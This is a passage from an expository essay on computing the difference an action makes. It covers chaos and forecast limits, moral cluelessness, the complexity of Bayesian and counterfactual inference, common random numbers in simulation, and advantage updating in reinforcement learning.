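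When the property holds with a small ρ, the tables of values can be much smaller. For 100 traffic signals in a row, each with ten combinations of state and action, a table for the whole row would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. A table that covers only one signal and the two nearest on each side has 100,000. *Scalable spectral representations for multi-agent reinforcement learning in network MDPs* (2024) extends the method to continuous states and actions, for which no table could list every case.

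But the agents in this work maximise the *average* reward across the network. If an action lowers the reward of each of a million distant agents by 0.001, the average falls by at most 0.001, while the total falls by 1,000. An agent that maximises the total therefore has to account for effects on agents further away.

Without discounting, the decay property can fail. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, consider agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step, so an effect counts just as much if it comes later. They prove that the property still holds if the influences on each agent's next state add up to less than 1, which is Dobrushin's condition applied from one step to the next.

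This sum includes the influence of an agent's present state on its own next state. A broken vase stays broken and an intact one usually stays intact, so a vase's influence on its own future is close to 1 even without counting the influence of people who might knock it over. The theorem therefore doesn't justify ignoring lasting changes, even distant ones.

### When small differences grow

In a chaotic system, small differences between two futures grow until the futures are no more alike than two picked at random. For example, a difference of one part in a billion that doubles every day would reach full size in about 30 days, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion.

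*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (2025) gives the general relation. If the starting error is δ, the largest acceptable error is ε and errors grow at a rate λ, the forecast fails after a time τ with

ε = δ × exp(λτ), so τ = ln(ε/δ)/λ

Halving δ adds one doubling time to τ. If errors double every day, each extra day of forecast needs one more bit of precision in the starting measurements, so a 60-day forecast would need measurements accurate to about one part in a billion billion.

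The real atmosphere is harder to predict because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. According to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026), early simulations of the large-scale circulation suggested that errors double in about 5 days, whereas the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found a doubling time of a few minutes for structures the size of thunderstorms. More precise measurements therefore extend the forecast by less and less. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from the second-largest scale of weather to the largest, 2.5 days from the third-largest to the second-largest, and so on, halving each time. Even an error that starts at the hundredth-largest scale reaches the largest in under 10 days, because 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … adds up to 10. Meteorologists call this finite limit the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from ordinary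 chaos, in which better measurements always allow forecasts further ahead.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

The traditional limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 estimate based on errors doubling every 5 days. It also cites detailed recent simulations in which errors level off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics.

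Actual weather forecasts have improved but still lose skill in the third week. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing operational AI forecasts in 2025. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that their errors are 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of its physics-based model for forecasts of up to 15 days. For large-scale conditions high in the atmosphere, *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) found that this advantage equals about a third of a day of extra forecast range. For the physics-based model, *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports steadily rising skill in week 2 but only a marginal trend in weeks 3 and 4.

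Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They took GraphCast, an AI weather model, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions for dates in 2020 until its output matched the weather that had followed. With the best starting conditions, its forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, a correlation of at least 0.6 between the predicted and actual departures from normal, and kept some skill for 33 days. The same starting conditions helped a second AI model much less, reducing its errors by at most 21 per cent, so part of the adjustment had compensated for GraphCast's faults. Starting conditions therefore exist from which GraphCast can track the weather for a month, but a forecaster would have to find them without knowing the outcome.

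AI models may also track large-scale weather well *because* they leave out the fastest-growing differences. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, and tiny differences in the starting conditions grew slowly. With one-hour steps, forecasts were useful for only 2 days, and tiny differences grew fast, much as they do in physics-based models.

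A model that takes 24 times as many steps also has more chances to make mistakes, so this comparison doesn't establish the cause. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at long time steps, predicted them about seven times as accurately as one trained on everything. Differences between its predictions also grew about eight times more slowly. They conclude that a model trained on coarse-grained data learns the average effect of small, fast events but not the rapid growth of errors that such events cause.

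*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts at once. They also failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors, although the test covered only one starting date.

An agent with a coarse world model can therefore predict that an action's effects will stay small when they actually spread. Leaving out fine detail may even help the agent forecast large-scale features, but it can't treat effects fading in its model as evidence that they fade in the world.

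### Different weather, same climate

When the walker in the umbrella example opens the umbrella, it disturbs the air, and two months later every storm on Earth may be in a different place than if the umbrella had stayed closed. Suppose it rains in a distant town on 30 per cent of days at that time of year. If the futures with the umbrella opened and left closed by then have nothing in common beyond the climate, the probability that it rains there on a given day in only one of them is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. But the chance of rain is 30 per cent in both, so the difference in expected rainfall is zero.

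The realized difference can still be very large. Over 10,000 independent days and places, the number of rainy days will typically differ by about 65 in either direction. If each rainy day matters as much as the walker's umbrella, which was worth 1, the actual result of opening it is almost entirely noise, even though the expected difference is still 1.

Hájek cites a similar example from the philosopher Caspar Hare, a wheel of fortune with alternating red and black sectors. Pushing the wheel slightly harder may change the result from red to black, but it doesn't make either colour more likely.

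Whether an action's expected effect falls to zero depends on the feature being measured. Driving a car unpredictably rearranges every later storm, but its carbon dioxide raises average temperatures very slightly for centuries. Coarse features can also stay predictable after the details become unpredictable. Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF's seasonal forecasts predicted the 2024 change in Pacific sea temperatures well, although nobody can forecast individual storms months ahead.

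This complicates lazy comparison, because an agent that recomputed every changed variable would never finish recomputing the weather. It can safely stop once a scrambled variable has the same probabilities in both futures and the same relation to everything else that affects utility. Matching probabilities alone were not enough in the example of the couriers and the flooded road. If the distant town holds a wedding on a fixed date, the chance of rain at the wedding is 30 per cent in both futures. But if one option leads the couple to choose the date from a forecast, the chance of rain on any given day may still be 30 per cent, while the chance of rain at the wedding is lower.

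An agent with difference-making risk aversion must consider more than the averages, even if they all agree, because merely opening an umbrella makes the agent's own contribution far more uncertain. This strengthens its reason to do nothing, unless it ignores unforeseeable effects.

### Cluelessness

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used the size of realized differences to argue against consequentialism. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. If the right action is the one with the best consequences, the bandit may have done something terribly wrong, although nobody could have known. Lenman argued that ordinary choices are similar because even small ones can affect who is later born, so the consequences we foresee are a tiny part of the total.

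Hájek contrasts such effects with the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond, which soon die away. Once a different child is born, that child's descendants and everyone they meet will lead different lives. Here rb stays above the threshold of 1 for as long as the population lasts.

One reply is that the unforeseeable consequences cancel in expectation. As far as the bandit could tell, the woman's descendants were as likely to prevent a disaster as to cause one. Lenman anticipated this reply. He imagined a commander choosing between two plans for D-Day, who knows only that a dog will break its leg under one of them. With so many lives at stake, Lenman thought, the dog gives the commander an extremely weak reason to choose the other plan. A defender of expected utility can agree that the reason is weak compared with the stakes, but hold that nothing outweighs it if the commander knows of no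 other difference between the plans, so the commander should spare the dog. The economist Tyler Cowen added in 2006 that some foreseeable benefits, such as those of stopping a nuclear attack on a city, give strong reasons.

In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of case. In simple cluelessness, the possibilities are symmetrical. Helping an old lady across the road might lead to a tyrant's birth, but not helping her is equally likely to do so. Greaves argued that we may then treat the unforeseeable effects as equal in expectation. In complex cluelessness, we have some reasons to expect one option's distant effects to be systematically better and others to expect them to be worse, but we don't know how to weigh these reasons against each other. A donation for bed nets, for example, saves children's lives and so may affect the size of the population. A larger population might speed up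 economic growth or put more strain on resources, and these effects need not cancel out.

Small changes in probability can then decide the matter. Suppose that the direct benefit of a donation is 10 and that its long-run effect is either +1,000, with probability p, or −1,000. The expected difference is

10 + 1,000 × (2p − 1)

This is 30 if p is 0.51 and −10 if p is 0.49. The donor should give only if p is above 0.495, and it is hard to imagine evidence about the distant future that would determine p so precisely.

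Greaves considered the possibility that a donor in this position has no single probability. If every value of p from 0.45 to 0.55 is reasonable, the expected difference could be anywhere from −90 to +110. In 2021 Andreas Mogensen examined a rule that forbids an option only if some alternative is better under every reasonable probability. Under this rule the donor may either give or not give. Mogensen concluded that the rule may not let us rank a charity that prevents malaria above one that grants the wishes of sick children. A critic can reject the rule or insist that a rational donor must settle on one probability, but the donor would then have to defend choosing, for example, 0.51 over 0.49.

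Hájek proposes using chances instead of facts about what would have happened. This helps in simple cases but doesn't supply the missing value of p in complex ones.

### When can an agent ignore distant effects?

An agent that leaves out part of an expected difference can't lose more than that part is worth. Suppose the karahi is worth 1 more than the burrito on the effects that the agent has calculated. If the remaining effects can't change this difference by more than 0.3 either way, the karahi is certainly the better choice. If they could change it by 3, the agent may choose wrongly, but it would lose at most 2. The agent can therefore leave out distant effects that aren't zero, as long as it has a limit on their expected value that is small compared with the difference it has calculated.

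Weak influence can provide such a limit, but the agent needs evidence that influence is weak in the world and not only in its model. It also has to add up the effects on everything it cares about, as in the example of the thousand small changes at distance 10. Symmetry can provide a limit even in a chaotic world. The diner has no reason to think that one lunch would lead to better storms or better descendants than the other, so the diner can leave storms and descendants out of the comparison.

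Neither argument applies to the donation. A donor who ignores the donation's effect on population is in practice setting p to exactly 0.5, and the recommendation to give depends on that choice.

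## How hard is the difference to compute in the worst case?

The diner could leave storms and descendants out of the comparison because neither lunch was more likely than the other to lead to better ones. An agent without such a reason has to calculate the effects it can't rule out, which in the worst case is as hard as calculating the whole value of an action.

### Four classes of problem

Complexity theorists count an algorithm as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. They sort problems into classes, and this section uses four of them. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a fast algorithm can check the evidence for a yes, such as a completed sudoku. #P contains the problems of counting how many candidate pieces of evidence would pass such a check. PP contains the questions of whether more than half of the candidates would pass. PSPACE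 contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes.

A problem is hard for a class if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, and it was still open in December 2026. Most researchers expect the answer to be no. If they are right, no fast algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem, though many individual cases may be easy.

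### A bet on a formula

Suppose a machine tosses fair coins to set three switches, x, y and z, on or off. A ticket pays 1 if the switches satisfy the formula

(x or y) and (not x or y or z)

and 0 otherwise. The baseline is to refuse the ticket and receive 0. Five of the eight settings satisfy the formula, so buying the ticket makes a difference of 5/8. With n switches and any other formula F,

Δ = (number of settings that satisfy F) / 2ⁿ

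The difference is above zero exactly when F has at least one satisfying setting. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-hard, so deciding whether the ticket is worth anything is NP-hard too. Calculating the exact difference is #P-hard, because multiplying it by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying settings.

Now suppose that refusing the ticket yields 1/2 with certainty. The ticket is then the better option if more than half of the settings satisfy F, and deciding whether they do is PP-hard for formulas in general.

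The alternative could also be a ticket on a second formula, G, with the same n switches. The first ticket is better if F has more satisfying settings than G. To turn this into a question about one formula, we add a switch w and write a formula that requires F if w is on and "not G" if w is off. The number of settings that satisfy it is

#F + (2ⁿ − #G)

where #F and #G are the numbers that satisfy F and G. This is more than half of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible settings exactly when #F is greater than #G. Comparing two uncertain tickets is therefore no harder than comparing one ticket with a certain 1/2.

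Computing only the difference is no easier in these examples, because everything that is hard to calculate is part of the difference. An agent that could quickly calculate the difference between the ticket's value and the certain 1/2 could add back the 1/2 to get the ticket's total value. If both options also came with a free ticket on a third formula, both totals would include that ticket's value, which is hard to calculate, but the agent wouldn't need it because it would cancel. Lazy comparison can save any amount of work on what the options share, but it can't reduce the work of calculating what differs.

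### Sampling and rare observations

The ticket is hard to value because it requires telling very small differences from zero. If there are 100 switches and only one setting of them satisfies F, the ticket is worth 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. An agent that wrongly treats it as worthless loses almost nothing.

An agent that accepts small errors can run the machine many times and average the results. By a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding, it can be 95 per cent sure that its estimate of the ticket's value is off by at most 0.01 after

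ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,400 runs

whether the machine has three switches or three million. If the estimate is that accurate, choosing the option that looks better costs the agent at most 0.01. When both options are uncertain, common random numbers can reduce the number of runs.

Sampling works much less well if the agent first has to take account of something it has observed. Suppose we add a red switch and ten blue ones to the n switches of F, all set by fair coins. A lamp lights in two cases:

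- The red switch is on, and the n original switches satisfy F.
- The red switch is off, and every other switch is on.

The agent sees that the lamp is lit. It can take a guaranteed 1/2 or bet that the red switch is on, which pays 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

If no setting satisfies F, the red switch must be off, so betting makes a difference of −1/2. If at least one setting satisfies F, the lamp lights for at least 1,024 settings with the red switch on, because the blue switches can be in any position. It lights for only one setting with the red switch off. The bet is then worth at least 1,024/1,025, so the difference is almost +1/2. The wrong choice now loses about half a unit in either case. Estimating the difference even roughly is NP-hard, because a rough estimate would show whether any setting satisfies F.

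An agent that samples has to throw away every run in which the lamp stays dark. If F has 100 switches and one satisfying setting, the lamp lights about once in 2.5 × 10³⁰ runs. A common observation takes far fewer runs. If it happens 1 time in 20, the agent needs about 20 runs for each one it can use. But a physician with fifteen independent test results, each of which 1 patient in 4 would have, needs to simulate about a billion patients to find one who matches.

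The machine with the lamp is a simple Bayesian network, a world model with arrows to each variable from the variables it directly depends on, and with probabilities for that variable given each combination of their values. Inference in such a network means computing the probability of one variable given the observed values of others. *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) credits Cooper with proving in 1990 that inference is NP-hard, and Roth with proving in 1996 that approximate inference is too. Roth's result applies even without observations if the estimate must be within a factor of two, because such an estimate must distinguish 0 from 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing any absolute error below one half is NP-hard when there are observations, as in the lamp example. *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity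 of Probabilistic Inference* (Kwisthout and Bodlaender, 2009) points out that the exact problem is harder still, since its yes-or-no version is PP-complete, meaning that it is both in the class PP and hard for it.

### Planning over many steps

An agent that acts more than once also has to consider its own later choices. Suppose a coin sets one switch, the agent sets another, and a ticket pays 1 if they match. The ticket is worth 1 if the agent sees the coin's switch before choosing, but only 1/2 if it has to choose before the toss. If the agent and coins take turns setting a long series of switches, and the ticket pays if the switches satisfy a given formula, the agent needs the best response to every possible run of tosses. Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1985 that it is PSPACE-hard to tell whether the best plan wins more than half the time, which is again a comparison with a guaranteed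 1/2.

Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that the difficulty of finding the best plan depends on how much of the world's state the agent can see. If the agent always knows the state, and there are few enough states to list, dynamic programming finds the best plan in polynomial time. If the agent sees the state only partly, the problem is PSPACE-hard. Its best action may then depend on everything it has seen so far, and with two possible observations at each of 30 steps, there are over a billion histories to plan for. Sampling can estimate how well any one plan does, but the agent still has to search for the best one.

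Comparing options still helps if the agent will do the same things later whichever option it takes now. The diner, for example, will do roughly the same things after lunch whatever they order. But a chess player choosing between two openings can't leave the rest of the game out of the comparison, because the best continuation depends on the opening.

### Treewidth

These results describe the worst models of a given size. Exact inference is fast on many others, and treewidth indicates which. We can find it as follows:

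1. Link each variable to its direct causes, and link those causes to one another.
2. Remove the variables one at a time. Before removing a variable, link all of its remaining neighbours to one another.
3. Find the largest group formed by a removed variable and its neighbours at that moment, and subtract 1 from its size.

The treewidth is the smallest number that any order of removal gives. In a row of houses where each one influences the next, no group needs more than two members, so the treewidth is 1. With yes-or-no variables, standard methods such as the junction-tree algorithm use a table of 2ʷ⁺¹ entries for a group of w + 1 variables. Their running time is therefore proportional to the number of variables but exponential in the treewidth.

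A model can have a high treewidth even when each variable has few links. In a 30 × 30 grid, each variable has at most four neighbours, but the treewidth is 30 and the largest table has about 2 billion entries. This affects lazy comparison, which also relies on sparse models. Lazy comparison is quick for any one setting of the background causes, but the agent must then average over all their possible settings, which is an inference problem.

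### Two worlds in one calculation

An agent can find the expected difference between two options by forecasting each one separately and subtracting, which takes about twice as long as one forecast. Separate forecasts are not enough for some goals. A doctor who gives extra weight to harm has to know how often the *same* patient would die with the drug and live without it. A donor with difference-making risk aversion has to know how much the difference varies. Anyone who asks what would have happened otherwise has to take into account what actually happened.

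The usual tool for such questions is the twin network, which Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994. It has one copy of each background variable and two copies of every other variable, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world. Each copy depends on the copies of its causes in its own world and on the shared background variables. We enter our observations in the actual world, then intervene in the imagined world and compute the outcome there.

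*On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) illustrates this with a circuit that adds two binary digits. One gate gives the sum digit and should output a high signal if exactly one input is high. The other gives the carry digit and should output a high signal if both inputs are high. Somebody sets only the first input high, and both outputs are low, although the sum should be high.

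Suppose each gate has a 1 per cent chance of being broken, and a broken gate always outputs a low signal. The sum gate must be broken. The carry gate should have given a low signal anyway, so it still has a 99 per cent chance of working. The condition of the gates is a background variable, so what we learn about it in the actual world also holds in an imagined one with different inputs. If both inputs had been high, the right answer would have been a low sum and a high carry, which the circuit would have given with 99 per cent probability. If only the second input had been high, the circuit would certainly have been wrong.

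A twin network has almost twice as many variables as the original and more links between them, which could have made inference far harder. Han and colleagues proved that its treewidth is at most 2w + 1, where w is the treewidth of the original. They start with the best order for removing variables from the original network, in which no group has more than w + 1 members. They then use the same order for the twin network, removing both copies of each variable one after the other. Each group then contains only the members of the original group and their copies, so it has at most 2(w + 1) members. Subtracting 1 gives the treewidth bound of 2w + 1.

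For yes-or-no variables, the largest table grows from 2ʷ⁺¹ entries to at most the square of that, 2²ʷ⁺². With w = 10, it grows from 2,048 entries to at most about 4.2 million. So any kind of model with low enough treewidth for quick forecasts also allows quick answers to two-world questions. The bound can't be improved by much, because Han and colleagues found a network with a treewidth of 2 whose twin has a treewidth of 4, one less than the limit.

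With N worlds that share their background causes, the limit on treewidth is N(w + 1) − 1. If w = 10, a clinic whose utility depends on how each patient would have done under three treatments may need tables with 2³³ entries (about 8.6 billion). With ten treatments, it may need up to 2¹¹⁰ entries. If the clinic only wanted the treatment with the highest expected utility, ten one-world calculations would be enough.

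Han and colleagues also measured the gap on random networks in which every variable determined by others had a background cause of its own. The best removal order is itself NP-hard to find, so they used quick approximate methods. One of these, called thinning, takes advantage of the fact that causes completely determine every variable outside the background, and drops some variables from the groups. These are the average widths over 50 networks of each kind, where width is the size of the largest group minus 1:

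| Variables before adding background causes | Most direct causes per variable | One world | Two worlds | Two worlds, thinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 27.1 | 50.8 | 40.5 |
| 300 | 3 | 40.1 | 72.4 | 61.8 |
| 300 | 7 | 114.4 | 215.1 | 178.8 |

The best two-world width was always less than double the one-world width, and for larger networks it was often only about one and a half times the one-world width. But table size grows exponentially with width. For yes-or-no variables, the widths in the second row correspond to about 290 million entries in one world and 3 trillion in two, even with thinning. An ordinary computer could handle the first calculation but probably not the second. Models with fewer background variables were much easier. Without the added background causes, the thinned two-world width for the largest networks was only 62.

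All of this assumes that the agent knows every equation in its model and the probability of every background cause, which it often can't learn from data alone. Han and colleagues note that some recent methods fill in the missing parts in several ways that fit the data and compute an answer for each. The limit from Han and colleagues applies to each of those computations.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

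Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag argued in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010) that no algorithm can do inference in polynomial time on arbitrary networks of high treewidth, although some other structure might make particular classes of them easy. Their argument assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above 1, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least about cⁿ time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied, where each clause of the formula contains at most three variables.

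Their argument starts from a theorem by Dániel Marx about constraint satisfaction, in which we have to give each variable a value so that every listed pair of variables has an allowed combination. Marx proved that if the hypothesis is true, then for any family of graphs whose treewidth has no upper limit, no algorithm can solve all constraint problems on those graphs in polynomial time.

Kwisthout and colleagues turn each constraint problem into a Bayesian network. Every variable of the problem takes a random value, and every constraint becomes a node that is true if its two variables have an allowed combination. Further nodes combine these results, and the last one is true only if all the constraints are. In their example, four variables can each take the values a, b or c, and only 3 of the 81 combinations satisfy all four constraints, so the last node is true with probability 1/27. In general,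 this probability is above zero exactly when the problem has a solution. A single node that checked every constraint at once could greatly increase the treewidth, so they use a series of small nodes, arranged so that the treewidth rises by no more than a constant. Fast inference on high-treewidth networks would therefore solve constraint problems quickly too, which would contradict Marx's theorem.

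In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, the subject of the post *The Exponential Time Refutation* on the blog of Fortnow and Gasarch (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, both algorithms count the satisfying settings of a formula with short clauses in a time of

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

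The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the running time eventually falls below cⁿ for every c above 1.

The argument of Kwisthout and colleagues has therefore lost its premise, and so has the 2009 lower bound by Kwisthout and Bodlaender, which also used Marx's theorem. Both conclusions may still be true, since nobody has found a fast inference algorithm for networks of high treewidth. The NP-, #P-, PP- and PSPACE-hardness results don't depend on the hypothesis, because they only show that one problem is at least as hard as others. The same is true of the completeness results that *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) proves for networks measured by their number of variables. Kwisthout and colleagues had pointed out that an algorithm could refute the hypothesis without showing that P equals NP.

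Much of what the hypothesis supported follows from other assumptions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had already argued that high treewidth makes inference hard. They assumed that some NP problems have no fast algorithm, even one given a short list of hints for each input size. Deleting and merging variables can turn any network of high enough treewidth into a large grid, and any planar network, meaning one that can be drawn without crossing links, fits into a large enough grid. Inference is NP-hard on planar networks, so we can encode a hard problem in any network of high enough treewidth.

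Chandrasekaran and colleagues also had to assume that the treewidth needed to guarantee a grid grows only polynomially with the grid's size. Chandra Chekuri and Julia Chuzhoy have since proved this, so only the assumption about NP remains. Under that assumption, the running time must grow faster than any fixed power of the treewidth, but inference can still be fast on a large network of moderate treewidth. For example, a network of a million yes-or-no variables with a treewidth of 20 needs tables of only about 2 million entries.

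Brunner and colleagues propose returning to Stearns and Hunt's 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis, which states that no algorithm can decide every formula of length L in a time of 2 to the power L⁰·⁹⁹, or any other fixed power of L below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because their exponents fall below n by less than any fixed power. Brunner and colleagues prove that this limit carries over to any problem into which we can translate formulas without making them much longer. Bayesian inference is such a problem, since a network needs only a few nodes for each variable and clause. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can do inference on every network of treewidth w in polynomial time multiplied by 2 to the power w⁰·⁹⁹. Existing methods take about 2ʷ, so they would be close to the best possible. But this shows only that some networks of high treewidth are hard, whereas Marx's theorem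 covered constraint problems on every family of graphs whose treewidth has no upper limit.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, assumes instead that no algorithm can find k points that are all linked to one another in a graph of n points in time F(k) × nᶜ, where F is any computable function and c is the same for every k. Under this assumption, Molter recovers limits for several graph problems, including colouring a graph with three colours so that linked points differ. Roughly, no algorithm for these problems can have a running time whose exponent grows more slowly than the treewidth. Three-colouring is a constraint problem of the kind that Kwisthout and colleagues translate into networks, which suggests a similar limit for Bayesian inference, though Molter doesn't discuss inference.

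The refutation also makes no difference to calculations of any practical size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this design become faster than the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT only at about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

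## How can the difference be estimated cheaply?

An agent that estimates the difference between two options by sampling needs more runs when the results vary more. It can often reduce that variation by using the same random numbers to simulate both options.

### Sharing the random numbers

Suppose an agent simulates the diner's next year after each of the two lunches. Illnesses, bills and chance meetings give the year's utility a standard deviation of 100, while the choice of lunch changes it by about 1. If X and Y are the utilities of the two simulated futures, then

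Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), equals the correlation between X and Y times their standard deviations. If the agent simulates the futures independently, the covariance is 0 and the difference has a variance of 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000. The standard error of an average is the square root of the variance divided by the number of runs, so a standard error of 1 takes 20,000 runs of each option.

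With common random numbers, the same illnesses and bills occur in both futures. If this raises the correlation to 0.999, the covariance is 9,990 and the variance of the difference is 20. The agent then needs 20 paired runs to reach the same standard error. When both futures have the same standard deviation, pairing reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 1/(1 − correlation). That factor is 1,000 here, but only 10 for a correlation of 0.9 and 2 for 0.5.

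In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) used public health models to compare matching every random event across two simulations with the usual practice of starting both from the same point in a list of random numbers. One model simulated 100,000 people with and without a treatment package that prevents deaths from bleeding after childbirth. When the package reached 10 per cent of mothers, the usual practice needed 38 times as many runs as matching did to estimate the deaths prevented. At 90 per cent coverage it needed only 3 times as many, because the two simulations had less in common.

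Matching also helped less as effects spread. In a model of HIV prevention, it reduced the number of runs needed 24-fold for infections averted after 5 years, but only 2.3-fold after 20 years and 1.4-fold after 50. By then the programme had affected most of the simulated population, so few people's lives were still the same in both futures.

### Runs that fall out of step

A computer usually produces random numbers in a fixed sequence that depends on a starting number, the seed. Giving both simulations the same seed seems enough to match them, but Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why it often isn't. Suppose that Ann and Ben each catch a disease if their random number is below 0.4, and that a vaccine lowers Ann's threshold to 0.2. If Ann falls ill, the program draws another number to decide how long her symptoms take to appear. The sequence starts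 0.3, 0.8, 0.1:

| | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vaccine | Ann falls ill | Delay before Ann's symptoms | Ben falls ill |
| Ann vaccinated | Ann stays well | Ben stays well | Not used |

Vaccinating Ann seems to have saved Ben too, although nothing in the model connects them. Ben stayed well only because Ann no longer used a second random number, so he got 0.8 instead of 0.1. The numbers for every later event shift in the same way. The average over many seeds is still correct, but most of the benefit of pairing disappears, and the covariance can become negative.

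Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, Ben, day 1". Ben then gets the same number whatever happens to Ann. The programmer must still decide which events in the two futures count as the same. If a patient sees a different nurse in each future, the random number could be labelled by appointment, and so carry over, or by patient and nurse, and so be drawn again. Both choices give the same expected difference, but they can give different answers about whether this patient would have caught the disease. Hájek doubted that the world contains such facts, and in a simulation they exist only because the programmer chose a labelling scheme.

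### When good luck for one option is bad luck for the other

Pairing can increase the variance of the estimated difference even when the runs stay synchronized. Suppose a street trader can sell ice cream, which earns 10 in sun and 0 in rain, or umbrellas, which earn 0 in sun and 8 in rain. Sun and rain are equally likely. The earnings have variances of 25 and 16, so with independent weather the difference has a variance of 41. With the same weather in both simulations, the difference is either +10 or −8, and its variance is 81. The trader would need about twice as many runs with pairing as without it for the same precision.

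This can happen in realistic models, such as the typical model of a firm's stock of goods in Wright and Ramsay's *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers* (1979). Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, show that it can't happen if a higher random number never lowers the result of either option. They advise checking what happens when events change order, because a delay may then help in one simulation and hurt in the other. They also cite a proof that the covariance of two single quantities is highest when their outcomes are matched in order of size, as in Meacham's theory.

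Yadav, Maliakkal and colleagues (2026), in *Using Common Random Numbers for Simulation-based Planning with Rollouts*, found a way to share some of the random numbers without this risk. In a rollout, the agent simulates one action and then follows a fixed rule until the end. Backgammon programs have used rollouts since the 1990s, and *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025) reports that choosing moves this way cut the error rates of various programs, sometimes by a factor of 5 or more.

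When two rollouts can differ in their first few actions but follow the same rule afterwards, Yadav and colleagues use separate random numbers for the early steps and shared ones after that. They proved that this never gives higher variance than independent runs, but the agent loses any benefit of sharing the early numbers. In their tests on practical tasks, sharing all the numbers always worked better than sharing none. They consider cases like the trader's uncommon, because a situation that is good for one plan is usually good for the other.

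### Why short time steps hide the difference

An agent that faces similar decisions repeatedly can learn the differences from experience instead of simulating each decision afresh. A common method, Q-learning, stores the total future reward the agent expects after each action. *Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993) showed that Q-learning works badly when the agent acts at very short intervals.

For example, suppose a driver expects a total future reward of 1,000, and steering badly reduces it by 2 per second. If the driver chooses an action once per second, the totals for good and bad steering are 1,000 and 998. With 100 choices per second, one bad action reduces the total by only 0.02 before the driver can correct it, so the totals are 1,000 and 999.98. An error of one part in a thousand in either total is then 50 times as large as the difference. As the time step shrinks to zero, so does the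 difference, although steering still matters just as much.

Baird's solution is to store the value of each state separately from the advantage of each action, defined as

A(x, a) = [Q(x, a) − max Q(x, a′)] / Δt

where x is the state, a is the action, the maximum is over all actions a′, and Δt is the length of a time step. The best action has an advantage of 0. Bad steering has an advantage of −2 whether the driver acts once or 100 times per second, since −0.02/0.01 is also −2.

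After each action, the agent adds the reward to the discounted value of the next state, subtracts the value of the current state, and divides by Δt. It then moves the action's stored advantage towards the result. If this changes the highest advantage in that state, the agent adjusts the state's value too. It also regularly shifts the advantages so that the highest is 0.

Baird compared advantage updating with Q-learning on a simple control problem, in which the agent had to bring a moving point to rest at zero without using too much effort. Advantage updating learned slightly faster when time steps were long and there was no noise, and more than 100,000 times faster when steps were short or there was noise.

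In *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, Harmon, Klopf and Baird then simulated a missile chasing a plane. Advantage updating learned with every time step they tried, from 0.05 down to 0.00005, while Q-learning failed as the steps became short. In some situations, the plane learned to turn towards the missile, which increased the distance between them later. But the researchers had to modify advantage updating, because the original form was too unstable to give meaningful results.

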